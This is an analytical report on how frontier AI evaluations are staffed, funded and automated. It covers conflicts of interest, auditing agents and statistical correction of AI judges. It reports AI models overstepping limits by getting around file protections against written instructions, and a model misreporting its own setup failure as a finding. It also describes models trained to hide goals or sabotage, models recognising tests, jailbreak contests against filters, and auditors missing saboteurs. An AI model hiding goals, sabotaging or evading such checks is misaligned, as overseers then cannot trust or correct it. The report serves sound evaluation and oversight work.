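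In a later contest, held in 2025, AISI and the security company Gray Swan invited the public to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their own rules, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 worked. Three people from METR could not have tried nearly as many, and the size of the collection of attacks makes it useful for testing later agents.

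A crowd's results are less reliable when it finds nothing. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past its new filters on ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to everyone for about a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

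The filters had changed between the two trials, partly because the first version refused too many harmless requests, so the larger crowd may not have been more skilled. Even so, an evaluator who treated the first result as proof of safety would have been too confident. Anthropic paid the winners of the second trial $55,000, or about $15 for each hour that people spent attacking the filters, and crowds are this cheap mainly because most participants earn nothing.

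Paid crowds can answer different questions. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, has more than 200,000 verified people in 45 countries. Its *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's research found consistent disagreements between groups of users that a single ranking of models hides. A team of ten evaluators in San Francisco and London would be unlikely to discover these disagreements by polling its own members.

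Crowds can also help build tests. In 2023, METR offered the public a bounty for ideas, detailed specifications and working versions of hard tasks for AI agents, though its staff still had to check the submissions. But crowds can't do the work that Apollo and METR have done inside AI companies, because a sensible company wouldn't let thousands of strangers read its internal transcripts or use an unreleased model.

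### Governments

Governments also recruit from AI companies. AISI's early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. A government institute can offer such recruits unusual access and some influence over policy, but rarely the same pay as those companies. AISI has advertised research jobs paying between £65,000 and £145,000. The top of the main American civil-service pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, less than the lowest salary METR offers for a research post.

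Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to insulate the body that approves and oversees IVOs from government salary caps, funding restrictions and political changes. It could be a nonprofit, like the body that accredits American engineering degrees. This would help with recruitment, but developers would have to comply with a nonprofit regulator only if a law required it.

Secondment gets around the pay limits because the expert's usual employer can keep paying some or all of the salary. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for an initial period of up to two years. They can't use it to borrow from a private company such as Anthropic, which excludes many of the best-qualified people, but someone on loan from a developer would be evaluating either their own employer or one of its rivals. A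 university researcher is a safer choice, but the agency must expect to lose that person at about the time they become useful.

### Friendships, desks and payment

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because of METR's own disclosures. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and that by the same standard METR might have to withdraw.

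One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That timing removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the connection shows how small the field is.

Embedding auditors in AI companies could strengthen such ties. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday staff drinks, and soon are almost friends with the people they should be criticising. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

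There is some evidence for this from banking, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Columbia Business School professor David Beim to examine how it supervised banks. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks. One person he interviewed had seen this happen within three weeks of starting the job. Those supervisors had legal powers and public salaries, and the banks could not remove them, whereas METR has none of these protections at Anthropic.

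METR's record so far is better than this would suggest. In November its reviewers said publicly that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, which Anthropic did not accept. But the embedded team had been announced only three weeks earlier, so its members had had little time to form personal ties. A similar disagreement in 2028, after two years of working together, would be stronger evidence of independence.

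Payment creates another conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues compare the present market with the one for credit ratings before 2008, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so strict agencies lost business, and investors bought risky mortgage securities with top ratings. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic has the same basic structure.

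METR avoids the most obvious form of this because it takes no funding from AI companies. But it has accepted other help from them, including non-public access and free computing credits for its research, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It also depends on each company continuing to invite it, which SE Gyges counts among METR's main weaknesses.

### Recusal, published evidence and pooled funding

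AI companies and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small, close-knit community, and that people from AI companies are well suited to evaluating models. Chiodo's view that an audit team must mirror the development team role for role partly supports this. An outsider can learn to question a developer's claims about its training methods, but someone who has trained a frontier model will know which awkward details tend to be left out of reports. Very few people outside the AI companies have trained one.

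Not every member of an evaluation team needs to have worked for an AI developer. The virologists who wrote SecureBio's questions had not built a language model, and neither had most of the people who broke models at DEF CON. The case for hiring from developers is strongest for a few roles, such as judging how training might have encouraged bad behaviour. For those roles, an evaluator could hire people who used to work for a developer other than the one being assessed.

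Recusal means removing people with a conflict of interest from a particular assignment. Kalkar and colleagues would recuse anyone who directly owns shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. This rule is easy to check, but it misses friendships, hopes of a future job and some family ties. For example, it would not by itself disqualify someone whose husband sat on the board of a developer's foundation.

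Stricter conflict-of-interest rules quickly make audits harder to staff in a small field. Suppose an audit team has ten roles to fill, and only three people in the field are qualified for each. If each person has an independent one-in-three chance of a conflict with the developer, there is a 1 in 27 chance that all three candidates for a given role have a conflict.

chance of filling all ten roles = (1 − 1/27)¹⁰ = 69%

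The chance falls to 31% with two candidates per role and rises to 96% with five. These numbers are invented and assume everyone is available, but they show why a rule that works for accountants could leave AI audits without a full team. A milder version would let a former Anthropic researcher explain Anthropic's methods to the team but give them no say in the team's conclusions.

OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods, which are waiting times before someone moves between an evaluator and a developer. These rules make evaluators less tempted to write a favorable report in the hope of a job. But evaluators already have few possible employers, so a long wait makes the work less attractive unless someone pays them while they wait.

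Publishing the evidence would make the evaluator's loyalties matter less, because other experts could check the reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to support the current talk of verifying and auditing. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, so a verdict depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly stressed repeatable tests as well as access.

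Redactions limit how far this can go. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Edwards told Krywko that redactions would still be "a political and commercial question". Anthropic could keep its promise and Edwards could still be right, because a detail about training can be both a genuine trade secret and the best evidence that something went wrong. The second auditor that Brundage and colleagues propose could check whether the published conclusion is fair, provided the developer didn't choose both auditors.

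Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund, with a separate administrator that would choose an IVO for each job and pay it from the fund. Neither developers nor IVOs would help run the administrator. A law would make developers pay fees into the fund, with higher fees for those whose systems take more work to evaluate. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating contested evaluations and give grants for training and better methods.

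The cost would be small for companies of this size. Thirty-six embedded evaluators, six at each of the six companies in the White House accord, would cost about $17 million a year at AVERI's rate. Anthropic expects to spend nearly 12 times that, at least $200 million a year, on its plans with Accenture. A pooled fund lacks a law to collect the fees and a body to spend them. It would also need enough evaluators to choose from, because an administrator with only METR available would make the same choice that Anthropic did.

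Developers could set up something similar without a law. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on whether to remove posts. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and a member can't lose the job without the trustees' consent. An evaluator with that protection could publish an unwelcome finding without immediately risking its income. But Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust, so an evaluator funded this way would be least independent when the money was about to run out.

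## What automated evaluators can take over

An automated evaluator is an AI system that writes tests, attacks a model, reads its records or grades its answers. One that only grades or classifies outputs is called an AI judge. An organisation that can't hire or borrow enough people can run hundreds of automated evaluators at once. In some evaluations, automated evaluators already do most of the testing. People still decide what to look for and what the results mean, which limits how much time automation can save.

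### How an auditing agent works

An auditing agent is an automated evaluator that investigates another model largely on its own. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. AISI has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company.

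An audit begins with a seed, a short written description of a concern and a situation that might bring it out. One seed in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, for example, deals with models that flatter a user having a manic episode. An AI system called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario. It makes up the user, writes the background instructions for the target (the model under test), and talks to the target as that user. It also fakes the output of any software tools the target uses. If the target pushes back, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

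After up to 30 turns, an AI judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 criteria, such as whether the target did something dangerous or noticed the test. The judge must justify each score in writing and cite specific messages. A full run covers more than 170 seeds and usually takes a few hours. A person then reviews the scores and reads the worst transcripts.

When it released Petri, Anthropic compared this loop with doing the same work by hand. In both cases, someone thinks of a hypothesis, for example that models will resort to blackmail to protect their goals, and designs a scenario to test it. The loop saves work after that, because people don't have to build the fake company or hold the conversations themselves.

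### Choosing what to test and building the test

Writing seeds is still largely a human job. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that Petri's developers spend most of their time thinking up behaviours and situations, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They then draft seeds, discard the weak ones, and read transcripts to see where the auditor went wrong. But once the seeds were written, two auditors and three judges turned version 2.0's 181 seeds into 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each model, and running the same seeds on next year's model would take hardly any more human time.

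AI systems can also build a test for a behaviour that someone else has named. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that designed, coded and ran such tests. In 88% of runs, the finished test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, which human evaluators are also most likely to miss. Anthropic has since released Bloom, an open tool for testing a chosen behaviour in depth, and built it into Petri. A current model would probably do better than 88%, though someone would still have to name the behaviour.

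Invented scenarios often look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Petri 2.0 added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and its developers rewrote many of the seeds. Together these changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47%. But in a more natural scenario, the opportunity to misbehave comes later and among duller material, and some models overlooked it, which an evaluator could mistake for good behaviour.

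Researchers use a "realism win rate" to measure how realistic an audit looks. An AI judge sees a transcript from an audit beside one from real use and picks the one that looks more real, so a perfect imitation would win about half the time. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (March 2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code to work with, and the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

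In November, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) went further by starting from real work. Lim and Neo took 100 public records of people using coding agents, cut each off partway through, and had an auditor continue it towards a situation they wanted to test. The continued sessions won 42% of comparisons, the genuine sessions they came from won 43%, and scenarios the auditor built from scratch won only 29%.

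Lim and Neo ran 900 of these audits on three models to see whether the models did more than the user had asked. Kimi K3 treated questions about a problem as orders to fix it about twice as often as the next model. It also kept getting around file protections after the project's written instructions forbade this, while the other two models stopped. Two people did this with public data and a cheap auditor, without any developer's private records. A small outside team can therefore now do work that used to need the developer's help.

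The method has limits. Each audit lasted at most three exchanges, too few for misbehaviour that builds up slowly, and public records are much easier to find for coding than for laboratory work. The target voiced some suspicion in only five of the 900 transcripts, but newer models may recognise a test without saying so. According to *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, the auditor in an ordinary Petri audit makes up the details afresh each time, so two runs of the same scenario are hard to compare. Finding out which detail set off the bad behaviour requires keeping the others fixed.

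### Finding what a model hides

Anthropic's July 2025 work included two agents that searched for problems nobody had described to them. One had to find the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret, a task Anthropic had earlier given to teams of human researchers. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The other agent held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to review many suspicious transcripts.

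Those figures are now outdated. In February 2026, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An investigator agent made 16 attempts to identify the hidden behaviour of each model with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool, which had another model write a wide variety of prompts.

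The scoring was generous because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. In a real audit, someone would have to work out which of the ten to believe. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even then, so an agent could do better than 58% today.

The reasons the agent failed may stay relevant after the figures are out of date. Some tools produced good evidence that didn't help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 87% of the time on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger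 training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a model with a naturally occurring flaw would resemble.

An agent can play the same hidden-goal game any number of times, starting fresh each time, whereas a person who has played it once knows the answer. This advantage over human auditors doesn't depend on skill. It let Sheshadri and colleagues compare 13 sets of tools on the same models, which would otherwise have taken hundreds of human experts who had never seen the answers.

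### Reading the results

An AI system can read far more transcripts than people can, but it may summarise them badly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested for this problem in the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. The auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds, along with scores and a summary report for each model. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

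The researcher judged all five models correctly. He thought it more than 97% likely that each saboteur was trying to harm Anthropic, and less than 50% likely for each harmless model. The agent's scores and summaries alone had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but left it out of its overall reports on the other two. Even the harmless models behaved erratically, and the few damning transcripts did not stand out in the averages. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

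At a minute each, reading all 2,100 would have taken 35 hours, so the agent saved at least 33. But two hours of work by someone who knew what to look for raised the number of saboteurs caught from one to three. The test was fairly easy in that the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, but unusually hard in that the harmless models were less well behaved than the Claude model then on sale. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if they had behaved as well as that model.

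### Attacking real systems

Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with ten professionals who searched a university network for security flaws. The better of two versions of their own agent, Artemis, came second with 95.2 points, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported 11 flaws, nine of them real. Eight of the professionals reported no false ones, so a client using Artemis would have had to spend more time checking its reports.

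Some versions of Artemis cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. That understates the experiment's cost, because a researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and one of the university's IT staff monitored the network. The software around the model also made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in Artemis but 38.6 and 19.4 in two other agents. Two more agents refused the task, and another found nothing. An organisation that buys access to a good model still needs an engineer who can get good results from it.

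These agents ran on models from 2025. In 2026, newer models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be harmless, so lack of ability is probably no longer the main obstacle to using models as red-teamers. Keeping them within the limits of the assignment may be harder.

Evaluators may also need a developer's permission to use its best model for attacks. They could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, report that the best open-weight model is about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. Such a model may be good enough for testing an ordinary company's defences, but the lag is a more serious handicap when the evaluator has to find out what the newest closed model can do.

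### Teaching an AI judge an expert's standards

A program can check whether code runs, but grading an essay or a medical answer takes judgement. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations, transfers some of that judgement to an AI judge. Senior experts look at the same AI answers and explain in interviews how they would assess them. Staff turn the explanations into written standards with fixed categories and examples. Other experts then label a set of answers independently, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. Engineers adjust the judge until its labels match the experts' as closely as possible. They may not change the standards during this step, because they could then redefine a good answer to suit the judge. Finally, they test the judge on answers they had held back.

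Forum AI tried this on AI systems that answer questions about the news. Two experts sorted about 150 cited sources into six types, and their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against the experts' final labels, the automated judge scored 0.81 on F1, which falls when a judge applies a label wrongly or misses a case. It scored 0.97 at recognising state-controlled outlets and 0.86 at deciding whether an answer was politically neutral.

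Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to devise their own grading rules without expert help. In spotting bad sources, the expert-trained judge's agreement with the experts was 0.79, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. The comparison gave Forum AI's method an advantage, because the agents saw no expert labels and could revise their rules only once. Some of the gap may therefore come from the labelled examples rather than the experts' reasoning. Even the expert-trained judge did poorly on the sourcing of whole answers, where its scores correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.37).

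This approach would suit some of the grading in a frontier evaluation. Experienced evaluators could probably agree on whether an agent exceeded its permissions in a given transcript, and an automated judge could then apply their standard to millions of transcripts. This would take some of the experts' time at the start, but a small number of them could then cover far more transcripts than they could read themselves.

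Automated evaluation is less promising for judging a developer's whole argument about risk. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research which found that experts' intuitions are reliable only where the subject has regular patterns and the experts learn how their judgements turned out. An evaluator who wrongly accepts a risk argument may get no such feedback for years. Experts also disagree about how to weigh the evidence, so an automated judge trained on a few of them would reproduce their opinions, with no assurance that those opinions were right.

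### Designing experiments and drawing conclusions

Many evaluations are research projects, and someone has to decide which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems make that choice on eight AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Twenty-four human experts, many of them recently at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, worked on the same problems, with at least two on each. Each expert or model described experiments in words, and the same AI programmer carried them all out, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. Every expert and model had up to 40 hours on one chip.

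Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert on each task:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing the model needed to reach the same score

A model that needs 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

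The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be true because most of the gains in a research project come early. A slightly better researcher can match the expert's final score in far less time without ending up much higher. For an evaluator with only ten days, the saved time could matter more than the slightly better result.

The models were worse than the experts at telling real results from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and an evaluator that works this way will sometimes report noise as a real result.

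Models also did worse when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score they were trying to improve. On the four tasks with a hidden-score version, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. But evaluators usually work without a score. METR, for example, gets no running score showing how many of a model's dangerous abilities it has found so far.

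Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as analysing data, planning research and drafting short articles. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks. Epoch graded their work against the standards it applies to employees, with 100% meaning it could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised work of that standard from an employee, and someone would have had to find and fix the mistakes.

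One of those mistakes would be serious in an AI evaluation. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An unskilled team makes the same error when it blames a model for the weakness of the team's own setup. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it.

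In the second round, in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newly tested models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In the first round, the models had done better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that involve judgement.

### How much time automation saves

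Suppose people spend a share s of their hours on work that an AI system can take over, and that this work then takes them k times less time. The whole job speeds up by:

speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If the automated share of the work, s, is 0.8 and that share goes 10 times as fast (k = 10), the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08, or 0.28, of the original time, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the automated part took people no time, the other 20% would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 5 times.

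The table applies the formula to the starting case (six developers) and the largest case (twelve developers) from the earlier staffing estimate.

| Share automated (s) | Time saving on that share (k) | Speed-up | Staff, starting case | Staff, largest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 31 | 136 |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 | 17 | 75 |
| 80% | 2 times | 1.7 | 19 | 81 |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 | 9 | 38 |
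| 80% | 100 times | 4.8 | 7 | 28 |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 | 6 | 26 |

Nobody has measured s or k for a frontier evaluation, so these figures are illustrations. They show that once AI systems have made 80% of the work ten times faster, automating more of the work helps more than speeding up that 80% further. In the starting case, automating another 10% of the work would reduce the number of people needed by three, while making the 80% a hundred times faster would reduce it by only two.

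The calculation of k includes the time people spend checking. If reviewing an automated evaluator's work takes half as long as doing the work by hand, k is only 2, however fast the machine is. In the saboteur test, by contrast, two hours of human reading replaced at least 35 hours, so k was above 17 for that step.

Automation would help a lot with short access periods. With a 3.6-fold speed-up, fitting an audit into ten business days would take eight or nine people instead of 30. METR could assemble a team of that size, but the developer would have to allow it enough use of the model that the automated evaluators didn't have to wait.

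Automation reduces the need for some kinds of staff more than others. The starting case needs about six people who can judge a developer's whole argument about risk. If their work is the 20% that AI systems can't do, the field still needs all six, while the number of other staff falls from 25 to two or three. Automation would then not relieve a shortage of people who can make these judgments, and it would leave fewer junior posts in which to train them.

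The formula also assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but people tend to run more tests when each one takes less of their time. If evaluators run ten times as many tests, and each test raises as many questions for people as before, a 3.6-fold speed-up still leaves them with 2.8 times their original hours of work. They would learn more about the model, but the staff shortage would get worse.

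Some evaluation work can't be automated even in principle. A human score for comparison has to come from people, and at $9,123 a run, one attempt by each of TasteVal's 24 experts would cost about $219,000. A person also has to negotiate access and redactions with the developer and sign the report.

### Whether people will keep the remaining work

People who expect human experts to be needed for some time can point to the choice of research questions, which TasteVal doesn't measure. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The agents fell well short of the human researchers. They were better at identifying the directions a field was taking than at turning them into specific approaches worth trying. Even when groups of agents were made up to 17 times larger, their performance levelled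 off well below that of the humans.

This measure penalizes an agent for proposing a good idea that no human thought of. Human researchers may also follow fashions that an agent would do well to ignore. But the newer models matched fewer human ideas than models trained before 2026, even though the newer ones might have seen the published papers, so this test gives no sign that the gap is closing.

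Those who expect the gap to close soon also have evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic built AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their approach to the open problem of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

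How fast models improve seems to depend on whether the task has a clear measure of success. TasteVal's three-month doubling comes from tasks with a quick, reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, a skill closer to judging what a result means. Models had closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction. At the present rate, they would close 90% of it by October 2030, nearly three years after the first Illinois audit year begins.

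An organisation hiring for those audits should therefore expect to need people who can choose the questions and interpret the answers, and fewer who only run tests. It would be risky to assume that this division will last ten years, or that it will disappear before 2028. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that humans are also needed for a reason unrelated to ability, which is that the public needs an evaluator visibly independent of the company being evaluated. A better model doesn't provide that independence, particularly if the same company built it.

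## How to check an automated evaluator

If an AI judge reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 1,000 for misbehaviour, the true number of bad transcripts is probably not 1,000, because the judge will have missed some and wrongly flagged others. Experts can measure both kinds of error by labelling a sample themselves, and then correct the total. But labelling takes some of the expert time that the judge was supposed to save.

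### Correcting the judge's total

The experts label their sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing their labels with those verdicts gives the judge's sensitivity (the share of bad transcripts it flags) and specificity (the share of clean ones it doesn't flag). For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 misses one bad transcript in five and wrongly flags one clean transcript in 20.

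Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 10% of transcripts, the estimated true rate of bad transcripts is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 6.7%. Out of 10,000 transcripts, about 667 are bad. The judge flags about 533 of those and misses about 133. It also flags about 467 of the 9,333 clean transcripts, so nearly half of its flags are wrong.

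This judge overstates any true rate below 20%, because false alarms outnumber misses, and understates any rate above 20%. Evaluators of frontier systems usually look for something much rarer than 20%. The judge would report 5.1% if one transcript in 1,000 were bad and 5.0% if none were.

### How many labels the experts need

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a sample. Suppose experts label 300 of the 10,000 transcripts at random and find 20 bad ones. The judge flagged 16 of the 20 and cleared 266 of the other 280, which gives the same 0.80 and 0.95 as before. The variance of the corrected rate is roughly:

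variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] ÷ (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the reported rate, n the number of transcripts the judge read, t the corrected rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The experts labelled m₁ bad transcripts and m₀ clean ones. In this example, more than three-quarters of the variance comes from the middle term, which is the uncertainty about false alarms. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, using Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples.

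| Expert labels | Bad | Clean | Interval around the 6.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, half of them bad | 100 | 100 | 0% to 11.2% |
| 300 at random | 20 | 280 | 3.0% to 10.6% |
| 1,500 at random | 100 | 1,400 | 4.9% to 8.5% |

An even split of bad and clean transcripts leaves too few clean ones to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. By Lee and colleagues' rule, the best mix here is about 4.5 clean transcripts for every bad one.

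The experts could also ignore the judge. Finding 20 bad transcripts in a random sample of 300 gives an interval of 4.4% to 10.1%, which is narrower than the corrected interval that uses the judge's labels on 10,000 transcripts. The judge's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to under 3% to improve on the experts' own count. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven AI judges on a benchmark where people choose between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on a human count. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest. On an easier benchmark, even a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, was accurate enough.

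Another method, PPI++, wastes less of the experts' work. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes it, the method starts with the failure rate the experts found in the sample, then adjusts it according to whether the judge flagged a larger or smaller share of the full set than of the sample. In this example, 300 labels with PPI++ are worth about 480 without it, so the judge saves more than a third of the labelling. The sample has to be drawn at random from the full set, because the method gives wrong results if the failure rate differs between the two.

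All this concerns counting failures, but an evaluator usually wants to find them too. The judge found 533 bad transcripts, compared with the experts' 20.

### Reusing error rates on a new model

Measuring a judge's errors once and applying the correction to every later model would save a lot of time, but it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, took a similar approach. It used a judge to decide which of 65,704 pairs, each from two different reviewers, were similar, and corrected for the judge's errors using 164 labelled pairs. None of those 164 paired two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the judge made errors at the same rate on human pairs, which it calls "a plausible but untested assumption".

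The assumption is riskier with models that may be hiding something. Suppose a new model misbehaves as often as the old one, in 6.7% of transcripts, but in subtler ways, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The judge then flags 7.3% of transcripts, and the old correction turns that into an estimated rate of 3.1%, which makes the new model look about twice as safe as the old one.

Fiedler found large differences of this kind between two ordinary models that were not hiding anything. The measure was sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 a one-percentage-point error in the reported rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected rate. In one of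 Fiedler's comparisons, using the same correction for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence.

The remedy is to label a fresh sample for each model, at least until the error rates prove stable. That requires much of the labeling work that sharing the labels was meant to avoid.

### Judges that favour their own answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model had written each one. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. Telling the models which one had written each answer reduced this bias by only about a tenth of a place.

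*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies of self-preference often counted it as bias when a model correctly ranked its own answer first. Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Their result doesn't necessarily mean that models recognise their own writing. A model that is wrong about a drug dose, for example, will probably give the wrong dose in its answer and then approve it as a judge.

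Stricter criteria don't remove a judge's bias toward its own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges to apply criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or a piece of code passes a test. When an output failed a criterion, judges could be more than 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if it was their own. GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to do so on the coding tests. That figure sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts right and the ratio compares two small numbers. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, enough to change the ranking of the leading models.

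These experiments used answers to questions, so the bias may be larger or smaller when Claude reviews transcripts of Claude breaking into a network. But the results are a good reason not to let a developer's model be the only judge of that developer's other models. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias extends to models from the same family, so using an older Claude to judge a newer one doesn't avoid it.

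### Mistakes that different developers' models share

Using another company's model helps less if it makes the same mistakes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that found judges also favour models that behave like them, whoever built them. An experiment on who appears to be asking, which Transluce published in August 2026, is a more surprising example of how similar models from different companies can be.

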